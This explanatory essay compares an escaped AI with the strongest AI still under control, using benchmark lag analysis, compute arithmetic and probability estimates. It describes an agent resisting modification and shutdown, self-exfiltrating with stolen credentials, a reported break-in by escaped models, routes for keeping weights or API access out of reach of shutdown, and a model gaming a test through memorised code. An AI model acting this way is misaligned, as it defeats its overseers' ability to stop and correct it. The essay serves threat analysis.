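# How an escaped AI would compare in capability and computing power with the best AI still under control

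## What is being compared

Companies that build advanced AI systems limit which tools and computers each system can use, and staff can switch it off. *Loss of control* is the usual name for a lasting failure of these limits. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped guide, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would take extreme effort or sacrifice, or be impossible. How much it would take depends partly on the resources people still have, which would include other AI systems.

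*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical escape. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, works inside a leading developer's research systems. After a routine change to its training rewards, the agent starts to act in ways that would protect it from modification or shutdown. Over several weeks, it obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and uses compromised credentials to copy itself to cloud servers outside the company. By the time researchers notice the unusual computing use and try to isolate the system, several outside copies are already running.

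Suppose the escaped agent runs on its developer's best model, perhaps the best anywhere. When the escape is discovered, the developer's competitors still have their own models, including some they have not released. Governments have their own models or can call on the companies, and some quite capable models are free for anyone to download. People could use all of these models to find the escaped copies and close the security holes those copies depend on. The comparison covers how capable each side's models are and how much hardware each side has to run and improve them.

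### Escaped AI and controlled rival

An *escaped AI* is an AI system that acts outside the limits set by its developer and that nobody currently directs or can stop at will. It may be back under control within a week, whereas loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, is close to permanent. "Escaped AI" is still narrower than some uses of "loss of control", which Bollinger and colleagues point out can cover anything from a chatbot that gets round a guardrail to a superintelligent agent that gathers resources across the world.

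The definition also doesn't depend on the AI's motive or the damage it does. A system that broke out only to cheat on a test would count as an escaped AI, even if it did no harm. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by contrast, is about autonomous systems that could do catastrophic harm. A model that spies stole and now operate would not count as escaped, however dangerous it was, because somebody is directing it. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* does include theft by outsiders, because it groups together all cases in which a model runs without its developer's safety measures.

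A *controlled rival* is an AI system that people can still direct and correct and could use against an escaped one. Counting every model that has not escaped would overstate the defence, because people might not be able to direct or correct the best of them.

A model can be unavailable simply because it refuses the task. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The commercial models that Hugging Face would normally have used refused to help investigate because examining the attack meant feeding them real hacking tools, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's AI agent went 'rogue' and hacked another company*. The company used an open-weight Chinese model on its own servers instead. A model can also do the work badly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated the break-in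 with the help of AI. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning and called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Misalignment is the more serious reason. A misaligned model tends to act against what its developers or users intend, and Bengio and colleagues list false information, concealment and resistance to shutdown among the possible results. Such a model might report that a network is clean when it is not, and the more capable it is, the harder its false reports would be for people to catch.

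The developer of an escaped model normally still has the original and could run many more copies than got out, but those copies would have the same tendencies as the escaped ones. After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model chiefly responsible and of the models derived from it. An escape can therefore deprive the defenders of a model as well as create an opponent. A developer might still use such copies for narrow jobs whose results people can check, with other systems watching them. Research on getting useful work out of untrusted models is called AI control. Bengio and colleagues describe it as nascent, so a comparison should count these copies for less than models the defenders can trust.

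### Weights, training compute and inference compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the model's *weights*. In training, a program runs the network on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The result is a very large file of weights. Whoever has that file and enough suitable hardware can run the model, and a copy is as capable as the original.

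Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, while copying the file takes only storage and a fast connection. Some developers publish the file, which makes the system an *open-weight model* that anyone may download. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, remarked in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* that such a model is already out of its owner's control on the day it is released.

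*Compute*, the field's word for computing power, is used in two ways. *Training compute* goes into creating or improving a model. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training, the first stage and the one that uses the most compute, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages, in which developers refine the model for particular kinds of work, need less. *Inference compute* goes into running a finished model. It determines how many copies can work at once and how long each can think about a problem. Thinking time has grown in importance because models that write out intermediate steps before answering solve harder problems, and every step uses inference compute.

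An AI that escapes with its weights keeps the full result of its training but leaves behind the hardware used to train it. It can work at its old level as soon as it finds machines good enough for inference. To improve, its copies could use more inference compute on each problem or refine the software around the model, but producing more capable weights takes training compute, possibly a great deal of it for large improvements.

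### Escape without the weights and escape with them

Escaping a test environment is much easier for an AI than taking its weights with it, because the weights are usually stored elsewhere. A reply to *But have the weights left the server?*, a forum post that followed the July 2026 break-in, describes the usual arrangement. An inference server holds the model and produces its text. A second server repeatedly calls the model, reads each response and passes on the actions. A third runs the code the agent writes. These are probably separate machines, and developers guard the first most closely, for instance by capping how much data can leave it. An agent that breaks out of the third machine may therefore reach the internet while its weights stay on the inference server.

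In an *escape without weights*, the AI acts on outside systems while still running on its developer's hardware. The developer usually doesn't know its hardware is being used this way. The AI's computing power depends on how much of that hardware it can use unnoticed. Redwood Research gives a range from the unused part of a training job's 100 chip-hour budget to most of a data centre. At the upper end, the AI would have more computing power than it could hope to get anywhere else.

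The developer, however, can still shut the AI down. Redwood Research observes that a company knows where its own data centre is and can shut the whole thing down, though this is expensive. But the company has to notice the problem first. In July 2026 the agents began to reach the public internet on the 8th, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity 11 days later, on the 19th. It reported that the workloads of that model family were shut down by the 23rd, and it halted all training and inference of the main model on the 25th.

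METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives some idea of how close such cases were a few months earlier. METR had access to internal models and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed whether AI agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

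In an *escape with weights*, a copy of the model's parameters runs on hardware the developer does not control. There is no single off switch, because each machine's owner can shut down only the copies on that machine, and would first need to know what is running on it. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) judged that authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden clusters run by agents with expert-level cybersecurity skills. The developer also loses control over what happens to the model next. Redwood Research points out that whoever runs the copy could retrain it to remove its safety training. However, the AI loses its free hardware and has to rent, buy or steal every chip it uses.

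Some confusion comes from an intermediate case, in which the agent's software, including its instructions and its record of past actions, runs on an outside machine while the model it calls stays in a data centre and answers requests over the internet. A commenter on the same forum post suggested that stolen credentials would be enough to keep this going, and Bollinger and colleagues describe a version in which the agent buys access from one or more commercial providers, as customers can now do under a pseudonym. This still counts as escape without weights, because the provider can cut the agent off. But the provider has to distinguish the agent's requests from those of ordinary customers, and an agent with accounts at several companies would survive losing one of them. The agent would be renting its computing power from the defenders, and its budget would determine how much it could use.

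### How able, and how many

Each side's strength depends on how capable a single copy of its model is, which the weights mostly determine, and on how many copies it can run and for how long, which inference compute mostly determines.

A side with *H* chips can run *N* = *H*/*h* copies of its model at the same time, where *h* is the number of chips one copy needs to run at a useful speed. In a hypothetical case, an escaped AI that has 10,000 chips and needs 10 for each copy can run 1,000 copies. A developer with a million chips and a model of the same size can run 100,000, or 100 times as many. Analysts usually count hardware in H100 equivalents, named after an Nvidia data-centre chip, so that they can add different chips into one total. The 2024 METR analysis treated 10,000 H100 equivalents as the threshold for a dangerous scale, and METR's researchers disagreed about how likely agents of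 minimal capability were to reach it.

The two parts affect each other. A larger model is often more able, but it needs more chips per copy, so a lead in ability can mean running fewer copies. Longer thinking has a similar effect. If a side gives each copy ten times as long on a problem, it will get through about a tenth as many problems with the same hardware.

The number of copies needed to make up for lower ability also varies by task. Let *r* be the number of copies of the defenders' AI that together get as much done on a task as one copy of the escaped AI. The defenders get more done on that task if their copies outnumber the escaped ones by more than *r* to one. In the example, they do so whenever *r* is below 100. For routine work, such as reading through server logs, *r* might be 2 or 3. For work that depends on an idea the weaker model never has, no number of copies is enough, and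 *r* is effectively infinite. Much of the disagreement about escaped AI is really about the size of *r*, though people seldom put it that way.

All of these quantities change over time. Stolen weights stay the same unless somebody, or the AI itself, trains them further, while other developers continue to produce new models. An escaped AI may earn or steal more hardware, and defenders may divert chips from paying customers or lose access to some. Bollinger and colleagues note a possible feedback loop, in which an agent with more resources becomes more capable and then uses that capability to get more resources. This loop isn't limited to escaped systems, since companies that sell access to their models and spend the proceeds on chips are already in one.

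People who first think about an AI escaping tend to reach one of two conclusions. One is that an AI that was the best in the world when it escaped would be ahead of anything people could send after it. The other is that it would be a few copies on scraped-together hardware, far outnumbered by the systems running in the world's data centres. Theorists have defended versions of both, and each can be true in a different month or for a different kind of task.

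To choose between them, one would need to know how large a lead the escaped AI would have over the best model that people could still trust and direct, and how large the gap in computing power would be, counting only what each side could use. One would also need to know how much extra computing power it takes to make up for a weaker model on the tasks that matter, and how the lead and the gap would change in the weeks and months after the escape as both sides tried to improve.

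## How far AI developers trail one another

If a developer's best model escaped, the strongest AI still under control would probably be another developer's, so how the two compare would depend largely on how far apart the developers are. The usual measure is the *lag*, the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. Measuring a lag requires a common scale for capability, and most of the estimates below use the same one.

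### One scale for many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because once the best models all score close to 100%, it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks of varying difficulty into the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory, the statistics examiners use to compare students who took different tests.

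Each AI model has a capability *C*, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The three numbers give the score that the model should get on that benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. The same ten-point gain on the index, from 140 to 150, should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

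Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores. A benchmark gets a high difficulty if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, but Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a model at 174 is not 16% more capable than GPT-5. When Epoch launched the index, five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

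The scores are also imprecise. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a 90% range of 155.4 to 165.8. Scores also change whenever Epoch adds data and refits its statistical model. OpenAI's o3, itself unchanged, scored about 144 in October 2025 and about 147 in May 2026. Small gaps therefore mean little, and comparisons are safe only between scores from the same fit.

### From points to months

To turn a gap in points into a lag, one divides it by the pace at which the best score has been rising:

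lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The previous high was 169, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the five-point gap equals about 4.3 months of progress.

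OpenAI closed the gap in eight days. On 17 November, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2. The 4.3-month figure can still be right, because it is how long the frontier would typically take to rise five points, not a forecast of OpenAI's next release. OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-6.2 Astra before Fable 5.2 came out.

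The lag is different again when counted from release dates. No released model had beaten GPT-6 Astra's score until 8 November, so on the day Fable 5.2 appeared, GPT-6 Astra was one day behind the frontier. Because capability reaches the public one release at a time, this lag can vanish or grow by months overnight. The trend smooths out these jumps, but it is an average, and individual developers move at different paces. The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put OpenAI's pace at 14.3 points a year and Anthropic's at 18 or 25, depending on whether one includes an estimated score for a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners. Five points take about 4.2 months at OpenAI's pace and 2.4 at Anthropic's higher figure.

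A developer's lag can be measured backward or forward. The *backward-looking* lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and it describes what the defenders would have on the day of an escape. The *forward-looking* lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. It is closer to how long an escaped model would keep its lead if nobody improved it, but it is less certain because it is a forecast. Published lags are nearly always backward-looking.

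### How the lead changes hands

An analysis posted on a forum in spring 2026 converted each developer's ECI scores into months behind a straight trend line for the frontier, rising about 15 points a year from April 2024. It recorded each developer's smallest and largest lags. A negative lag means that a model was ahead of the trend line on that date.

| Developer | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) |
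|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

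Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had their smallest and largest lags within a single month. In February 2025, one release cut Anthropic's lag from 7.1 months to 1.2. Between releases, a developer's lag grows by a month every month because the trend line keeps rising, so a large maximum lag partly reflects a long wait between models.

Meta and Mistral had their longest lags when the data ended. Meta had ample money and hardware, which suggests that resources alone don't keep a company near the frontier. But Meta later closed most of its 19-month lag. On 8 April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scores 155.1 in Epoch AI's figures. GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, scores 2.6 points higher, a gap of a little over two months at the trend rate.

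The top places kept changing during 2026. In late July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led the index, with Anthropic's Fable 5 at 161 and Opus 5 at 159 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*). By 23 October GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic then led alone for eight days in November.

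The defenders' position would therefore have depended on which company's model escaped and when. If GPT-6 Astra had escaped on 8 November, the best publicly released rival would have matched it, and a day later the best rival would have scored five points higher. If Fable 5.2 had escaped in its first week, the best public model from any other company would have scored five points lower.

### Open-weight models

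Anyone can run an open-weight model, so defenders would have at least these models even if every closed model were unavailable or refused to help, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, a gap of about seven points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points.

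These figures don't seem to fit the conversion, since at 14 points a year, eight points should equal almost seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when a model has caught up. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To test significance, it redrew the benchmark scores at random many times and refitted the index each time. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the draws. An open-weight model can therefore count as equal to a closed model even when it is probably weaker.

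The April 2026 release of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows the effect. Its central estimate was 151.6, still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But the 90% ranges, 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, overlap so much that the two could easily count as level under a 5% rule. Epoch would then measure the lag from a later date, which makes it shorter.

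When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining difference from seven months is unsurprising because the frontier advances in jumps, not always at the trend rate. Six months is the better figure for judging which past model an open-weight model probably equals.

The measured lag is longer for hacking skills. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026 and matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In August, the UK AI Security Institute had put the cyber gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

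The lags of three, four, then six to seven months don't establish a steadily widening gap, because the step from three to four is small and the cyber figure of six to seven comes from a different index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says the cyber version adds 34 security benchmarks and rescales the results to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The cyber index can show that a model is better at hacking than at other things, but not whether hacking skill is advancing faster than general ability.

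GLM-5.3 can look level with the frontier or well behind it, depending on the test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, it scored 84.5%, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Comparing when models became able to build attacks suggests a gap of several months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated, complete attacks by itself. About five months later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3 (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but in Epoch's own test GLM-5.3 also built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

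### American and Chinese developers

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between the United States and China resembles the gap between closed and open models. In July 2026, scaling01 used Epoch's method to measure the gap between the two countries, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Preliminary benchmark results gave Kimi K3 a score of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. That score fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, which gives a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Comparing the two countries' trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months.

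The forward-looking lag was much longer. If both trends held, Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The 90% band ran from about nine months to more than 14. An escaped frontier model might therefore stay ahead of the best Chinese models for longer than the backward-looking figure suggests, even if nobody improved it. The forecast uses an estimated score for Mythos Preview, which had no official score.

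The gap is much smaller on the index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind and the trends would cross in late 2027. More than half of that score comes from agent tasks and short coding problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. Kimi K3 did better still on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself selected, beating GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. Those benchmarks included no serious mathematics tests, however, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. An average score hides the fact that Kimi K3 had caught up in some kinds of work and was half a year or more behind in others.

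Trailing developers catch up partly through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers has a similar effect. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing large-scale distillation attempts to Chinese companies. Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). scaling01 adds that following is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which directions work.

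Distillation requires a leading model that answers followers' questions. If the model they had been learning from escaped and its developer shut down the original, followers would lose that help. Past lags may therefore understate how long a follower would take to catch up without distillation, since they reflect whatever help it gave.

### Where the measure can mislead

Developers can train their models towards the benchmarks people watch. Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, and considers it plausible that their developers train harder for the public ones. A 2026 forum analysis of 17 benchmarks estimated that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Part of this difference may come from how the models are tested. Testers often run open-weight models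 through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation lowers the score.

Memory can inflate a model's test results even when nobody intends it. The security firm Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that knows the original code can spot what has changed without understanding why the change is dangerous. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the result doesn't show that the gap between open and closed models is wider than it appears. But such tests are a weaker guide to how either kind of model would handle code it had never seen, such as an unfamiliar intruder's tools.

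Some of the strongest models have unreliable scores or none at all. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so outside testers could not evaluate it. They could test Fable 5, but its safety filters interfered. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the filters passed about 8% of the tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Most testers used Anthropic's programming interface, which refused flagged tasks by default. They could have Opus 4.8 retry a refused task or count it as a failure. Either choice can lower a closed model's measured score and make its followers look closer than they are. Release schedules have a similar effect. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies often test a finished model for months before release, while Chinese developers use those months to keep improving theirs.

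Most of these errors make the gap between closed and open models look smaller than it is. They matter much less in comparisons among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all sell closed models and face similar pressures.

### What a lag says about ability

How much a four-month lag matters depends on the task. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, the model with the "4.3-month lead". That was about twice the rate of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, which both scored about 21%.

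Even so, the index didn't necessarily understate the gap. Epoch's formula predicts how a model five points better than GPT-6 Astra would score on a given test. The last column of the table shows the predicted scores for slopes between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The comparison is rough because the true slopes of these four tests could lie outside that range. The figures for the other three tests come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

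| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 | Expected with five more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 65.5% | 69.9% | 74–84% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 41.4% | 51.4% | 51–67% |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | about 21% | 41.3% | 28–43% |
| RoboDojo (simulated two-armed robot) | 29.8% | 64.9% | 39–55% |

A five-point lead could produce the doubling on freelance projects. Fable 5.2 gained less than expected in programming and considerably more than expected in controlling a robot. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on AutomationBench with 53.9%. A company that is months behind overall can be level or ahead in one kind of work, and after an escape the relevant comparison would be in the skills that hiding and searching require.

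The formula also implies that a given lead matters most on tasks of medium difficulty. If both models almost always succeed, or almost always fail, a five-point lead makes very little difference. The value of *r*, the number of defending copies that get as much done as one escaped copy, therefore depends on the task as well as the lag.

The gap in ability that a given lag represents also depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. At 14 points a year on the index, a follower four months behind trails by 4.7 points. If the frontier's pace doubled, as it might if AI sped up research inside one developer, the same lag would be 9.3 points. By the rough equivalence between points and task length from the index's launch, the leader could then complete tasks three to four times as long as the follower could, instead of about twice as long.

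## Whether the escaped AI would be the strongest in existence

Epoch can score only models that outsiders can test. An AI that escaped from a leading developer might be one the public had never used, and the strongest AI still under control might be just as little known outside the company that built it.

### Models the public does not see

In an August 2026 report on the risks from its most capable models, which covered events up to 15 July, Anthropic disclosed two models that it had kept for internal use. Model 1 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that it routinely trains and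 tests many exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, it was 1.5 points ahead, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. If that test behaved like the benchmarks in Epoch's formula, with a slope between 0.08 and 0.21, the difference would correspond to 2.4 to 6.4 ECI points, or roughly two to five and a half months of progress at the usual pace. Part of the difference may be noise, because the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than its successor, Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work without a full set of general skills, in which case the ECI would understate its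 ability as a researcher.

Anthropic was also unsure, writing that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability. If Model 2 had escaped, Anthropic could not have told the defenders exactly how far ahead the model was.

OpenAI also has stronger models than it sells. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer thought their newest models were safe to release, citing more than two dozen people who knew of internal discussions. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), the same people said that both companies had unreleased models much more capable than their public ones. They gave no scores, and staff who want their employers to slow down have some reason to stress how strong the models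 are. Mathematical results independently support their account. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, an unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove results on hundreds of problems. These results don't show how good the models would be at breaking into computers or hiding on them.

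A model usually stays internal for a few weeks to several months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026, when its staff were already using the model heavily. General users got a model of that class on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in early August because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), and on 18 August still described it as upcoming.

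Some models are never released, though public ones may soon overtake them. Fable 5 scored 161 on Epoch's index in July, so an unreleased model that scored 1.5 points higher than Fable 5 on Anthropic's index would have been at or near the top. By late October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 on Epoch's index. The comparison is rough because the two indexes aren't identical, but the unreleased model was arguably the best in the world in July and probably several points behind a public one three months later.

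The public may not get a model's full capability even after its release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. The filters that do this are separate from the weights, so a stolen or self-copied set of weights would run without them. A company defending its network with Fable 5 could therefore face an attacker running the same weights, while getting only Opus 4.8's help with those hacking requests.

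### How a steady delay can hide a growing gap

If a developer releases every model a fixed time after finishing it, the public frontier stays the same number of months behind the internal one. As with a lag between developers, the gap in points depends on the pace of progress. With a three-month delay and progress of 14 points a year, the gap is 3.5 points. Suppose progress inside the company then doubles to 28 points a year. For the next three months, the company releases models it finished before the change, so outsiders still see the old pace and have no reason to suspect a change. In those months the internal frontier rises by seven points and the public one by 3.5, which widens the gap to seven. The public trend then speeds up too, but the gap stays at seven points, and it grows again if research accelerates further.

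Something like this may have begun in 2026. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. The revision was small, so the part of the acceleration hidden from the public was still modest in the autumn.

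None of this means that an escaped internal model would face only public ones. The other developers hold models back too, and what counts is the difference between the delays:

gap between A's and B's internal best = gap between their public best + points gained per year × (A's delay − B's delay in months) ÷ 12

If two companies are level in public and both hold their models for three months before release, they are also level internally. If A holds its models for three months and B for one, A is ahead internally by 2.3 points at the usual pace. The formula assumes that both companies progress equally fast, which is the hardest part for outsiders to check.

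Public rankings can be misleading, as Anthropic's eight-day lead in November 2026 shows. OpenAI must already have had most of GPT-6.2 Astra when Fable 5.2 came out, so an AI that escaped from Anthropic that week would have had a much closer rival than the rankings suggested. Either company may also have had an even better model that it did not release.

Release delays can differ more between companies as they adopt different safety rules. In August, OpenAI introduced new safety practices because of Astra, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) raised the possibility that the two companies would therefore release models on different timelines. Anyone who watched only the releases could then mistake OpenAI's caution for slower research and underestimate how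 much it could contribute to a defence against an escaped AI.

A rival developer's internal model helps others only if the developer lets them use it, and it might hesitate to connect a half-tested system to other people's networks during an emergency. A hospital or bank under attack would probably have only public models at first, so it would face the full gap between internal and public models. For the developers themselves, or a government that could call on them, the fairer comparison is between one company's best internal model and another's.

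### Three conditions

Take the leading developer to be the one with the best public model. An AI that escapes is then the strongest in existence if it comes from that developer, if it is the best model the developer has (released or not), and if no rival holds a better unreleased one. Suppose the chance of the first is 0.5, the chance of the second given the first is 0.6, and the chance of the third given the other two is 0.8. Then

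0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24

or about one escape in four. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and other defensible choices give very different answers: 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.07, while 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.50.

The product also leaves out cases where a developer that trails in public is secretly ahead. If half of all escapes come from developers other than the public leader, 60% of those involve the developer's best model, and one in five of those models is secretly better than everyone else's, these cases add 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06 and bring the total to 0.30.

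The chance that the escaped AI comes from the leading developer would be about a third if escapes were equally likely at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three companies nearest the top, and lower if developers further back had escapes too. The leader's models are better at getting round restrictions, which raises the chance. Weaknesses shared by several companies bring it back towards an equal split, because a flaw at a common supplier lets out whichever model is being tested, whether or not its developer is in the lead. An outside partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's models reached the internet, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* refers to an earlier count of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor".

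The way developers test new models raises the second chance. To learn how dangerous a new model can be, they switch off the safeguards it would have when released to customers and have it attack practice targets. The newest models therefore do a lot of hacking with the fewest restraints, at a time when their developers know least about them. Anthropic acknowledges that such tests are safe only when the environment properly contains the model. Heavy internal use adds to the risk. OpenAI gave a few staff access to a model trained for very long tasks, then suspended the access because the model failed in ways the company's tests had missed (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)).

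However, the best model is only one of many that could escape. Most exploratory models are not their developer's strongest, and customers run older and cheaper models in very large numbers. A developer can also limit its best model to a few people and monitor it more closely, as OpenAI did in its limited trial.

The third chance depends on how close the leading companies are and how much they hide. It rises if research speeds up inside only one company. It falls when two companies are level, because each is then about equally likely to have the better model in reserve. A value of 0.8 therefore looks too high for November 2026. Using 0.5 instead lowers the product to 0.15.

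### Which models have left their test environments

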